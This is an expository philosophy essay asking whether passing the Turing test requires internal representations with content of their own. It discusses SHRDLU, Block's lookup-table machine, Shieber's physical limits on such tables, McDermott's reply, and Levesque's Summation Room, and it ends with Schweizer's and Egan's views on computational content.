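# Does passing the Turing test require internal representations with content of their own?

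## The claim and the terms it uses

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The machine passes if judges cannot do so reliably. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and philosophers have argued ever since about what passing it would show. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a machine could converse as well as a person only if it contained internal structures that stand for things, and if those structures had meaning in their own right, not only to the people who read them.

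Much depends on what "stand for", "in their own right" and "unless" mean in that sentence.

### Turing's game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. In the version most people now have in mind, the judge has to tell the machine from a person, whose sex doesn't matter.

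Typing keeps looks and voices out of the test, but Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. His imagined witness declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and after about thirty seconds gives the sum as 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A person might well make the same mistake. The argument about a machine's internal workings starts from the breadth of these questions.

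He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, these figures belong only to the prediction, and an experimenter can change the length of the conversation and the success rate without changing the test. People often take the figures for the pass mark.

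Turing foresaw the objection that his game is unfair to machines, since a machine might do something that should be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play well. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

"Sufficient" and "requires" describe the same relation in opposite directions. If passing the test is sufficient for thinking, then nothing passes without thinking, so passing requires thinking. The view about the machine's insides has the same logical form, with meaningful internal structures in place of thinking. It implies nothing about things that fail. A dog would fail a Turing test, but that wouldn't settle whether any of its brain states are about anything.

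Turing did not defend this view. The judge in his test sees only typed replies, and Turing wanted to allow machines that work even if their engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how.

### A database of toy blocks

It helps to have a real machine to point at when defining the terms. SHRDLU was a program that conversed in typed English about a table holding blocks, pyramids and a box, and that moved them about with a simulated hand. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in his doctoral thesis (Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*). It could not have passed a Turing test. It had one subject, and in the thesis's sample conversation it stops at the word "steeple" because its dictionary has no such entry. But its insides are easy to read. The database behind that conversation includes these three entries:

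```
(#IS :B4 #PYRAMID)
(#COLOR :B4 #BLUE)
(#CONTAIN :BOX :B4)
```

The relation comes first, followed by the things it relates. A colon marks a particular object, and a hash sign marks a property or a relation. In English, the statements are "B4 is a pyramid", "B4 is blue", and "the box contains B4".

A **data structure** is an organised set of items stored in a machine, which the machine's processes read and change. SHRDLU's database is an example. At one point in the conversation, the user tells the program to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put it into the box. The program moves a blue block, `:B10`. Whenever an object gets a new location, a routine looks up what now supports it and, if the support is a box, adds an entry recording that the box contains the object. (Another routine deletes the old entry when an object leaves.) So the database gains `(#CONTAIN :BOX :B10)`.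 The user then asks what the box contains. The program searches for everything that can fill the last place in a `#CONTAIN :BOX` entry and finds `:B4` and `:B10`. It looks up their kinds and colours in other entries and answers "the blue pyramid and the blue block".

The program put that reply together from entries that it also uses to answer other questions, rather than retrieving a reply Winograd had stored. When next asked what supports the pyramid, it names the box. When asked how many blocks are not in the box, it correctly answers four, since the database lists five blocks and one has just been put in. A **lookup table**, by contrast, pairs each possible input with a ready-made output, so it would need a separate line for the answer to each of these questions for each arrangement of the blocks.

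The three sample entries contain three **tokens** of the symbol `:B4`. A token is one occurrence of a symbol or state, and the type is what the occurrences have in common. Someone who asks what `:B4` means may be asking about the type, which Winograd introduced as a name, or about one token and what it does at a given moment.

The **content** of a state or symbol is what it is about and how it describes that thing, so that it can be correct or mistaken. Philosophers traditionally call being about something "intentionality". In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate it by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. They also point out that this is an odd relation, because people can believe in something that does not exist, such as Poseidon, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. If the third sample entry has the content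 Winograd intended, it means that the pyramid is in the box, and it would be false if the pyramid were taken out and the entry left unchanged.

**Covariation** is a reliable statistical or causal link between an internal state and something else. SHRDLU's updating routines create such a link, since the third entry comes and goes as the pyramid enters and leaves the box. Covariation differs from content in at least three ways. First, it runs in both directions. You can infer the entry from the pyramid's position as well as the reverse, but the pyramid is not about the entry. Second, a state can covary with many things at once. The same entry covaries with the coordinates in another entry, which give the pyramid's location, and with the shape on the display screen. Third, when a correlation breaks down on some occasion, it becomes weaker, not false.

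A **representation** is an internal state that a system uses as a stand-in for something and that therefore has content. For example, SHRDLU's procedures consult the entry for the pyramid when they answer a question or plan a move, and they have no other access to the pyramid. How much use a state must have before it counts as a representation is disputed. The usual criteria also include whether the state can be wrong, whether it can stand in for something absent, and whether the system exploits a match between the state's structure and that of its subject.

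Engineers use the word "representation" more freely. Winograd calls the product of his program's sentence analysis an "internal representation", meaning something the system can obey, answer or add to its stored knowledge. He expressly declined to give a philosophical answer about the status of a symbol such as `#BLUE` and gave a practical one instead. So a data structure that programmers call a representation may or may not have content in the sense just defined.

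SHRDLU's blocks, hand, table and box existed only in a simulated scene, and the display routines drew the picture on the screen from the database itself. `:B4` could therefore be about an imaginary pyramid, a shape on the screen, or a set of coordinates in the computer's memory.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

If the entries do have content, the obvious explanation is that Winograd and his users gave it to them. He picked the names, and the program would give the same replies if a programmer replaced `#BLUE` with some other string throughout, including in its dictionary. **Derived content** is content that a symbol has only because users or designers interpret it that way. Words and pictures are the standard examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that a sound is a word only if speakers have given it a meaning.

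Dennett and Haugeland show how readily the idea extends to computers. They imagine putting an encyclopedia's text into a computer and turning its index into a system that answers typed questions. The system seems to be as much a tool as the printed volumes were, even if naive users might take it for another person, and any aboutness it has seems to be a by-product of how people use it. A chess computer looks more independent, since some of its states are about the position on the board and it has the goal of beating its opponent. By the same reasoning, though, its aboutness is also derived, because people built it as a tool or a toy. They call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument.

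**Intrinsic content**, also called "original" or "underived" content, is content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Human thought is the usual example. If a woman thinks that it is raining, her thought is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

The word "intrinsic" has a second meaning in philosophy. A property is intrinsic in this sense if a thing has it regardless of its history and surroundings. A coin's mass is intrinsic, for example, but its status as legal tender is not.

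A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam separates the two senses. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks to its inhabitants just as Earth looks to us, but the clear drinkable liquid in its lakes is a substance he labelled XYZ, which has a different composition from H2O. The inhabitants also call it "water". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case, an ordinary person on either planet would describe "water" in the same terms, yet one is thinking of H2O and the other of XYZ. The difference comes from each thinker's surroundings. If Putnam is right, thoughts about water are not intrinsic in the second sense. They can still be intrinsic in the first, because no interpreter was needed to make them about one liquid rather than the other.

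The claim about passing the Turing test uses the first meaning, that the machine's content does not come from interpreters. That content may still depend on the machine's history and on what it has been connected to. Whether any content could exist without such dependence is a question about all minds, including people's. Confusing the two meanings would make the claim too easy to dismiss. A critic could point out that a machine's states owe their content to its past or its environment and conclude that the content is not the machine's own, but by the same reasoning a person's thoughts about water would not be that person's own.

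Philosophers disagree about whether even people have intrinsic content. Dennett and Haugeland count Jerry Fodor and John Searle among those who believe in it. Searle holds that a computer's symbols have only the content that people give them. Dennett and Haugeland themselves reject intrinsic content, arguing that a shopping list in the head has no more original content than one on paper.

### The argument in steps

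With these terms in place, the case for the claim can take the following form.

1. Conversation in a Turing test is open-ended. The judge may raise almost any subject and may follow up any answer.
2. A finite machine cannot store a ready-made reply for every turn that such a conversation might take.
3. A machine that passes must therefore build its replies from internal structures that it uses again and again.
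4. Those structures work because they stand for the things under discussion.
5. Their content is not lent to them by users or designers.

It follows, if every step holds, that a machine that passes contains representations with intrinsic content.

The second step concerns real computers, and Turing noted that most of these have only a finite store. He estimated that the Manchester machine of the time could store about 165,000 binary digits. SHRDLU is a small example of what the third and fourth steps describe. It answers many questions correctly from a few entries, and a natural explanation is that the entries stand for the blocks and the box. The fifth step needs a separate reason, because the automated encyclopedia also answers questions. Defenders of the step can argue that there may be nobody to lend the internal states their content. The judge sees only the replies, and the engineers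 may have built a working machine whose operation they cannot describe, a possibility Turing allowed for.

The argument contains four claims about what passing the Turing test requires. Each adds something to the one before, so a person can accept the earlier claims without accepting the later ones.

- **Structure.** The machine must have internal structure beyond a store of ready-made answers. This is the outcome of the first three steps. A machine that passed by looking up whole replies would refute it.
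- **Representation.** The structure must represent, which is the fourth step. A counterexample would be a machine that builds its replies from reusable parts when none of the parts stands for anything.
- **Determinacy.** What the structure represents must be determinate: there must be a fact about which thing a given state stands for. The fourth step takes this for granted when it speaks of "the things under discussion". The choice between an imaginary pyramid, a shape on the screen and a set of coordinates shows what is at stake, since SHRDLU's replies would be the same on all three readings.
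- **Ownership.** The determinate content must be intrinsic, as the fifth step has it. A machine would refute this if it passed with representations whose content came wholly from its makers and users.

### What "requires" can mean

In all four claims, passing the Turing test "requires" something, and that word can be read in at least three ways that differ in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two of them when it discusses whether passing guarantees intelligence, and the same distinction applies to content.

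In the *logical* sense, passing requires content if no possible machine, however large or strange, could pass without it. This is the most demanding reading, because one coherent description of an exception refutes it, even if nobody builds the machine. The philosopher Ned Block proposed such an exception, a machine that looks up every reply in a table.

The *physical* sense covers only machines that could exist given the laws of nature and the size of the universe. Block's machine may be logically possible but physically impossible, if its table could not fit in any universe like ours. The *practical* sense is narrower still and covers only machines that people could build with the materials, time and methods they have. A requirement can hold in the practical sense but not in the physical one. Perhaps engineers will only ever reach human-level conversation by building machines that represent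 things, even though another design that nobody will ever find would also have worked.

Each of the four claims has three senses, which gives twelve theses, and an imaginary machine that refutes one may leave the others unaffected. Block's table bears on the structure claim in its logical sense, but it may have no bearing on what a company's next conversational program has to contain.

A weaker position holds only that passing is good evidence of content, without claiming that it requires content. Similarly, footprints on a beach are good evidence that someone has walked there, although a carved block of wood could have made them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Turing himself saw his test in roughly this way, as evidence of thinking. A pass raises the probability that the machine thinks, and raises it further when the conversations are long, the judges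 skilled and the trials many. Later discoveries can also cancel this evidence, as in the philosopher James Moor's example of a machine that passes but turns out to have been operated remotely by a person. The pass would then no longer be evidence about the machine, but the discovery would not settle what a machine must contain to pass unaided.

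## A machine that looks up every reply in a table

Ned Block's lookup machine, nicknamed "Blockhead", is the best-known counterexample to the claim that a machine needs a particular kind of internal structure to pass a Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often call it a knockdown objection to the test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used it to argue that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence. Since the machine contains almost nothing but stored replies, it also bears on whether good conversation guarantees internal representations with content of their own.

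### How the machine works

Block begins with all the conversations that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so there are finitely many of these conversations, though the number is enormous. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who pick out the ones in which everything one party says is sensible. Their standard can be loose, so that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense". To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as one character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

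The programmers record the sensible conversations on a tape, and the machine uses the tape like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge answers with C.
4. The machine finds every conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

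In a variant, the programmers write a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, and the conversations form a tree. The computer scientist Drew McDermott draws a few of its branches in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If the judge opens with "It's so sunny today", the machine follows that branch and types "Gee, the forecast was for rain". If the judge then admits to lying, the machine follows the next branch and types "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The tree takes up less room than the list because it stores an opening shared by several conversations only once, but the machine still only matches the judge's words and copies out the stored reply.

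The computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who wrote about it in 1956, before Block did (*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007). They noted that a machine with a "suitable dictionary" of responses to every possible input would meet Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense of the word.

### What follows about intelligence and content

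Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of the pun. Yet the machine does not pass by luck, because it has a reply ready for anything the judge might type. Block concludes that even a general capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. He calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

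His view allows an intelligent machine to work differently from people. He grants intelligence to imaginary Martians whose minds run on different principles, and he excludes only processing as elementary as the lookup machine's. His verdict also doesn't depend on where the replies came from. In a footnote, he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

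Getting from intelligence to content takes a further step. Suppose the judge asks "Aunt Bertha" about her husband, and the tape holds the reply "His name is Herb". That sentence has derived content, because the programmers wrote it in English. But the machine doesn't use it as a stand-in for Herb. If someone changed the reply to "His name is Stan", Herb would still be the husband in every other branch of the tree. In SHRDLU, by contrast, changing one entry about a block would affect the answers to many questions. On the accidental tape, the sentence lacks even derived content, because no one wrote it.

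So in the logical sense, the machine is a counterexample to the structure claim, and therefore to the claims about representation, determinacy and ownership.

A defender of the claim could reply that the lookup machine does have an internal representation. It has to keep track of its place in the tree, and that place covaries with what the judge has typed, so perhaps it represents the conversation so far. If so, it represents typed text, not husbands or the weather, and a combination lock represents the numbers already dialled in the same way. Defended on this basis, the claim would be very weak.

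Another objection is that the programmers must know the test's length in advance. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

### How long a test the table could cover

Block estimated that the tape for an hour's test would hold about 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, but he replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Whether passing the test physically requires internal representations with content of their own is a separate question, and Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated what the laws of physics allow.

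He starts from the rate at which speech carries information. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, it carries about 16.7 bits a second. Each bit doubles the number of conversations that the table must tell apart, so an hour of talk, at 60,000 bits, needs about 2^60,000 entries. That number has some 18,000 digits. The longest test that a store can cover is

```
t = log2(α r^3) / (k β)
```

Here r is the radius of the store in light-seconds, and α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere of radius one light-second. The capacity of the whole store is therefore α r^3. The logarithm converts that capacity into the number of bits of speech the store can handle, and dividing by β, which is 16.7 bits a second, converts those bits into seconds. The term k is the number of one-way trips a signal must make across the radius during the test. With k set to 1, t is the length of the whole test.

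Shieber takes the largest conceivable store to be a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light-years, half the distance light could cover in the age of the universe. He puts one bit into every Planck volume, a region about 10^-35 metres across. Physicists expect that storing information more finely would take enough energy to create a black hole. This store holds about 5 × 10^183 bits, or roughly 2^610. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives just under 37 seconds.

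Even that estimate is too high, because most of the store is too far away to be of use. In 37 seconds, a signal can travel at most 37 light-seconds, so an entry farther away could not affect the conversation before it ended. A store with a radius of 37 light-seconds covers only about 27 seconds of conversation. Repeating the correction barely changes the result, which settles at 27.1 seconds and no longer depends on the size of the universe.

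| Store | Density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest store whose radius a signal can cover during the test | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
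| A sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | One terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Most of the assumptions lengthen the test that the table could pass. The figure of five bits a word is deliberately low, to allow for how predictable English is, and a higher figure would shorten the test. The formula also gives each conversation only one bit of storage, although a typed reply takes up many. Work in quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which would reduce the limit from 27 seconds to 18.

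The 37-second figure may be too low for the tree version, where only the judge's words create new branches. A conversation in which both parties spoke equally could last about twice as long. Shieber also mistakenly uses 1.6 × 10^35 as the number of Planck lengths in a metre. The correct number is about 6.2 × 10^34, but using it changes the result by only a quarter of a second.

None of these adjustments matters much, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of table entries required by about 100,000. A five-minute conversation, the length in Turing's prediction, would need 2^5,000 entries.

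Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is not a valid objection to the test. In a blog post summarising the result, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he says that such a machine could pass a test of only a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all". This is a good answer to the worry that a real machine might pass by lookup, but it doesn't address Block's claim about logical possibility, which does not depend on there being room for the table.

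Block suggested two ways in which something like his machine might be physically possible. First, matter in some region might be infinitely divisible, so the tape could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. Second, a hybrid might combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's keyword-matching program of the 1960s.

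McDermott gives an example of such a trick. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate subtree for each name the judge might give. A programmer could merge these subtrees by giving the program a storage location for whatever name the judge types. This saves a lot of space, but the program now has a stored item that it reads, changes and uses in many different replies. A hybrid with enough of these tricks to fit into the universe would no longer be a counterexample to the structure claim.

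### What a judge can learn from a sample

A judge hears only a few of the conversations that a machine could have. Monkeys typing at random might produce an hour of sensible replies, so passing once does not prove a general capacity. Shieber's 2007 paper addresses this with an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a questioner tests a claim with random challenges. A false claim may survive a few challenges, but its chance of surviving them all shrinks rapidly as more are added.

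Shieber compares the Turing test to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling 75 out of 100 random ones. Its chance of handling 750 out of 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 10^27.

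A lookup table small enough to fit in the universe covers only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations longer than a minute or so, so it would almost certainly fail a series of Turing tests of that length. Shieber therefore argues that passing such a series shows that a machine can converse in general and has not memorised its replies.

The argument works only if the judges' questions are a random sample that the machine's makers could not predict. Shieber points out that a transcript is worthless to outsiders if the judge kept to topics the program could handle. He claims only to have defeated Block's objection, and leaves open whether some other objection to the test succeeds.

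### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott challenges Block's view that the machine, if it existed, would be mindless, a view that Shieber's arithmetic does not address. He first rules out a table written by people acting out the conversations. An actor could answer the judge live. A huge crowd could instead record a reply to everything the judge might say next, a larger crowd could work two exchanges ahead, and so on until the recordings cover the whole hour. McDermott argues that the judge is still communicating with the actors at every stage, only with a longer delay.

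The table therefore needs a different origin. McDermott assumes that cognitive science might one day produce a program that models a mind like Aunt Bertha's, with the possible exception of conscious experience. The program reads what the judge has typed, works out a reaction with the help of a "knowledge base", updates the knowledge base, and waits for the next input. The knowledge base might contain these entries:

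```
married(me, husb)
name(husb, "Herb")
```

A computer can turn this program into a table by applying fixed rules. It lists every input the judge could type and makes a separate branch of the program for each. Within a branch, the input and the contents of the knowledge base are known, so the computer can work out the program's reply in advance and replace the computation with that fixed reply. It repeats this for each later exchange in every branch until the table covers the full hour of conversation.

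Compilers, which prepare code to run on a computer, make similar changes on a small scale to speed the code up. McDermott proves that the end product has the same form as Block's table. The program's replies stay the same throughout, and he sees no plausible point at which it could lose whatever mental states it had at the start. He concludes that nobody can simply assume the table has no mental states.

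He does expose a weakness in the usual way of picturing the case, which is to imagine a clerk who looks up replies without understanding them. The clerk's lack of understanding doesn't show that the machine lacks it too, because a computer is not a clerk. We also learn little about a machine from its tree of possible conversations, since any program that runs for an hour has such a tree, even a program full of beliefs about Herb. Block's argument therefore works only if the machine stores the tree branch by branch.

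On the question of content, though, the details of McDermott's proof favour Block. As the transformation proceeds, the answer "Herb" appears in a huge number of branches, until the program no longer needs its knowledge base and discards it. The program still types the same replies, but it has lost the entry that stood for Herb, which it consulted whenever it needed the husband's name and which could have been wrong about him.

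The transformation is gradual, so there is no sharp boundary. A half-transformed program would look up its replies for the first half hour and consult its beliefs for the second. But a gradual change can still be large, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

McDermott could answer that the replies inherit their content from the program that produced them. Intrinsic content may depend on a system's history, so this answer has some merit. But it makes the table a record of thinking done elsewhere, like the transcript of an interview. To fill in the replies, the computer has to work out the model's reaction to every possible input. If the model has mental states when it runs, they occur while the table is being built, as the actors' did. McDermott calls the transformation mindless, but that describes the rules for rewriting the program, not the reactions computed along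 the way. If a table made by actors only relays their thoughts, the same is true of a table made from the model.

Block had already allowed for replies of this kind. He says it makes no essential difference if the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say. His machine would still match strings and copy out the next line.

### Adding a demand for compression

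Another response is to add a condition to the test. Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed that the machine must also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", as Sanghi and Dowe (2003) report in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. The reason for this condition comes from inductive learning, which is finding general theories that fit particular data. On the approach they favour, minimum message length, the best theory is the one that allows the shortest message stating first the theory and then the data, encoded with the theory's help. Newton's laws are a good theory in this sense because a few equations replace long lists of observations. A lookup table has no such compression, since it lists every reply separately.

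The extra condition would certainly disqualify Block's machine, but a judge who reads typed replies can't check it directly, so anyone who adds it accepts Block's point that the internal processing matters. Block draws the same conclusion about a similar proposal, which counts a machine as intelligent only if it avoids an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. And if testers demand compression, we learn nothing about what conversation itself requires from the fact that successful machines compress. Shieber's calculation is more useful here, because it shows that any real machine that passes a test of reasonable length must use some alternative to listing its replies.

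However, compression does not guarantee content. A program can shrink text files by exploiting repeated strings of letters, without any of its internal states standing for anything the text describes. *Compression and intelligence* (Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das, 2011), a later paper that shares an author with the proposal, is also more cautious about the link with intelligence and warns against a naive view of "intelligence as compression". A narrow task makes it easier to examine what a compact program must contain, and the computer scientist Hector Levesque offers one in a thought experiment about adding numbers.

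So Block's machine refutes the claim in its logical sense, whatever the size of the universe. The structure claim survives in the physical sense, and so in the practical sense too. In this universe, a machine that can reliably hold an open-ended conversation for more than a minute or so must build at least some of its replies from parts it reuses. The arithmetic doesn't show whether those parts have to stand for anything.

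## A rulebook for adding numbers: what a small program must contain

Nobody can write out all the reusable parts a machine would need for an open-ended conversation, so it is hard to tell whether those parts stand for anything. The parts needed for addition would fit in a pamphlet. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) imagined a person who cannot add but produces correct sums by following a book. He meant this as a simpler substitute for John Searle's better-known Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book.

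### The Summation Room

Someone passes a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers on it into the room, and the person inside has to pass back the sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and continues until the twentieth number leads to a printed entry, which is the sum. The person copies it out.

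Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this isn't adding, any more than phoning a friend for the answer would be. Book A is Block's lookup machine with sums in place of sentences, and it is physically impossible for the same reason. It needs 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. (The usual estimate is nearer 10^80, which makes the shortfall larger.) An incomplete Book A wouldn't help, because a store of 10^20 entries, about the largest Levesque thought anyone could build, would cover only one list in every 10^180. Shieber's calculation ruled out tables for conversations longer than a minute, but a table for these sums is impossible even though each question fits on one page.

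Book B is the pamphlet. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, and four procedures:

- **PROC1** takes two digits and finds the two-digit entry where the row for one meets the column for the other. Row 9 and column 6 meet at 15.
- **PROC2** takes one digit and a three-digit number, and combines them by using PROC1 three times.
- **PROC3** takes a three-digit starting number and a column of twenty digits, and applies PROC2 to each digit in turn.
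- **PROC4** applies PROC3 to the ten columns of the sheet, from right to left.

The person needs to match and copy digits but doesn't need to know that they have anything to do with quantities. Suppose the twenty numbers on the sheet end in these digits:

```
7 4 9 8 3 8 5 5 9 6 1 9 7 3 8 4 9 6 7 9
```

PROC3 starts from 000 and produces a new three-digit number after each digit:

```
000  007  011  020  028  031  039
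044  049  058  064  065  074  081
084  092  096  105  111  118  127
```

The step from 096 to 105 shows PROC2 at work. The next digit in the column is 9.

1. The person looks up 9 with the last digit of 096, which is 6, and finds 15. The 5 becomes the last digit of the new number.
2. The person looks up the leftover 1 with the middle digit, 9, and finds 10. The 0 becomes the middle digit.
3. The person looks up the first digit, 0, with the leftover 1, and finds 01. The 1 becomes the first digit, which makes 105.

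The column ends at 127. Following PROC4, the person writes 7 as the last digit of the answer, puts a 0 in front of the remaining two digits to make 012, and begins the next column from 012 instead of 000. If the digits in that column add to 83, PROC3 ends at 095. The person then writes 5 to the left of the 7 and begins the third column from 009. After adding the leftmost column, the person writes down all three digits to complete the answer. The addition takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries.

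### What the carry is

The number passed from the first column to the second, 012, is the carry. To anyone who can add, it means twelve tens.

The carry does well on the usual criteria for content. The procedure uses it, since the second column starts from it. It can be wrong. If the person misreads 012 as 021, the final sum will be too high by ninety. It also stands in for something out of reach. The first column is still on the sheet, but the procedure never goes back to it, and the later steps receive only the carry from it. And the three-digit numbers change in step with the quantities they seem to stand for, which is why the answer comes out right.

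The carry is 12 whenever the last digits add up to anything from 120 to 129. It contains only the information needed for the rest of the sum. Book A has nothing like this, because although the person's place in the book also depends on the numbers read so far, every different list leads to a different place.

Levesque says that a person who follows Book B is literally adding, and that anyone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and the book uses unfamiliar marks in place of our digits. He compares this to Bob, who speaks French, Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language even if he doesn't know that it is hers.

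Book B also relies on a table, but Levesque distinguishes adding from looking up answers by whether the procedure generalises. With perhaps one more page, Book B would work for any list of numbers of any length, which Book A could never do. He also considers two more books. Book D works like Book B but handles two columns at a time, with a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. He counts both as adding, in base 100 and base ten billion. But he wouldn't call using Book C adding if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, because a single use of the device would give the answer.

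Levesque thinks no procedure, however devious, could produce all the sums without adding. Once the table is too big to build, the only option is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If a procedure does this for any list, without outside help, he would call it addition however odd it looked. Similarly, a multiplication method published in 1962 looks quite different from the one children learn and needs far fewer steps, but it is still multiplication.

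This is partly a decision about how to use the word "addition". If every general method of getting sums right counts as adding, then by definition nobody can get sums right in general without adding. That supports the structure claim, but it doesn't settle what any state of the procedure stands for.

Levesque then argues that it is ludicrous to suppose that someone could fake an unrestricted conversation but not the sums, because the right replies depend on the messages in a far more complicated way than a sum depends on its numbers. The comparison has a weak point, because conversation tolerates more error than addition. A judge's question has many acceptable answers, including "I don't know", whereas a sum has only one, and the judge may miss a mistake.

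### Computing without content

Book B is what computer scientists call an effective procedure, a finite set of instructions that a machine or a person can carry out without knowing what the symbols mean. Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, argues from this definition that computation does not need content. The marks and the rules determine every step, so the person in the room would begin the next column in the same way even if 012 meant something else or nothing.

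One of his examples is a machine that reads two symbols and writes a third:

| First symbol | Second symbol | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the machine computes "or", because the output is true when at least one input is. If the meanings are swapped, it computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. The machine does the same thing either way. Schweizer concludes that there is no independent fact about what its symbols mean.

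The same reinterpretation works on Book B. Each numeral can stand for 2 raised to that power, so that "3" stands for 8 and "5" stands for 32. Given 3 and 5, the procedure produces 8, which now stands for 256, and 256 is 8 times 32. On this reading, the person in the room is multiplying, and the carry stands for 2^120, not 120. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths for the same reason. Levesque could answer that the people outside hand in ordinary numbers and want a sum. That would settle which reading is correct, but only by giving the marks derived content.

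Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from cases like these. According to Dewhurst, Mark Sprevak calls the position that a physical process must have representational content to count as a computation the "received view", and most experts on computation apparently hold it. Sprevak argues that we need content to say which computation a machine performs, because the symbols alone don't settle whether it computes "or" or "and". Dewhurst thinks that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should reject the received view. Schweizer agrees, and holds that the formal procedure alone fixes the computation and that which truth function we read into it is a separate question.

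Schweizer accepts that brains and machines contain internal maps and structures that mirror their surroundings, and he doesn't mind if people find it convenient to call them representations. He denies only that anyone could be mistaken about what such a structure is "really" about. Schweizer (2008), in *Cognition without content*, sums this up as "representation without intentionality". He thinks the image of the moon on an animal's retina differs from the moon's reflection in a pond only in degree and complexity. He takes the same view of human thoughts, so he isn't claiming that machines lack something that people have.

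Schweizer is right that the content of the carry is not an extra force acting on the next column, but it doesn't follow that the carry has no content. A burn from the sun and a burn from a lamp can be physically alike and heal in the same way, but only the first is sunburn, because of where it came from. Content could likewise be a fact that depends on a state's history or surroundings and adds nothing to its effects. Schweizer's argument does require his opponents to say what that fact is, and nothing in the pamphlet supplies it.

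### Two kinds of content

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between these two. *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2014) begins with an adding device. On her definition, a physical system computes addition if we can pair its states with numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. To describe a device as computing a function is to treat its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers or other mathematical objects. Egan calls this *mathematical content* and thinks that computational theories of the mind need it.

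Mathematical content doesn't depend on the device's surroundings. Egan's example is a theory of how the brain moves a hand towards an object, in which one step subtracts the hand's position from the object's. A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and some buried treasure relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

*Cognitive content*, her other kind, is what the states are about in the world, such as hands, edges or treasure. It belongs to what she calls an "intentional gloss", which theorists add to show how the mathematics explains the ability they set out to explain. In the Summation Room, the person would do the same thing whether the sheet listed the takings of twenty shops in cents or the populations of twenty towns, but 012 would mean $1.20 in the first case and 120 people in the second.

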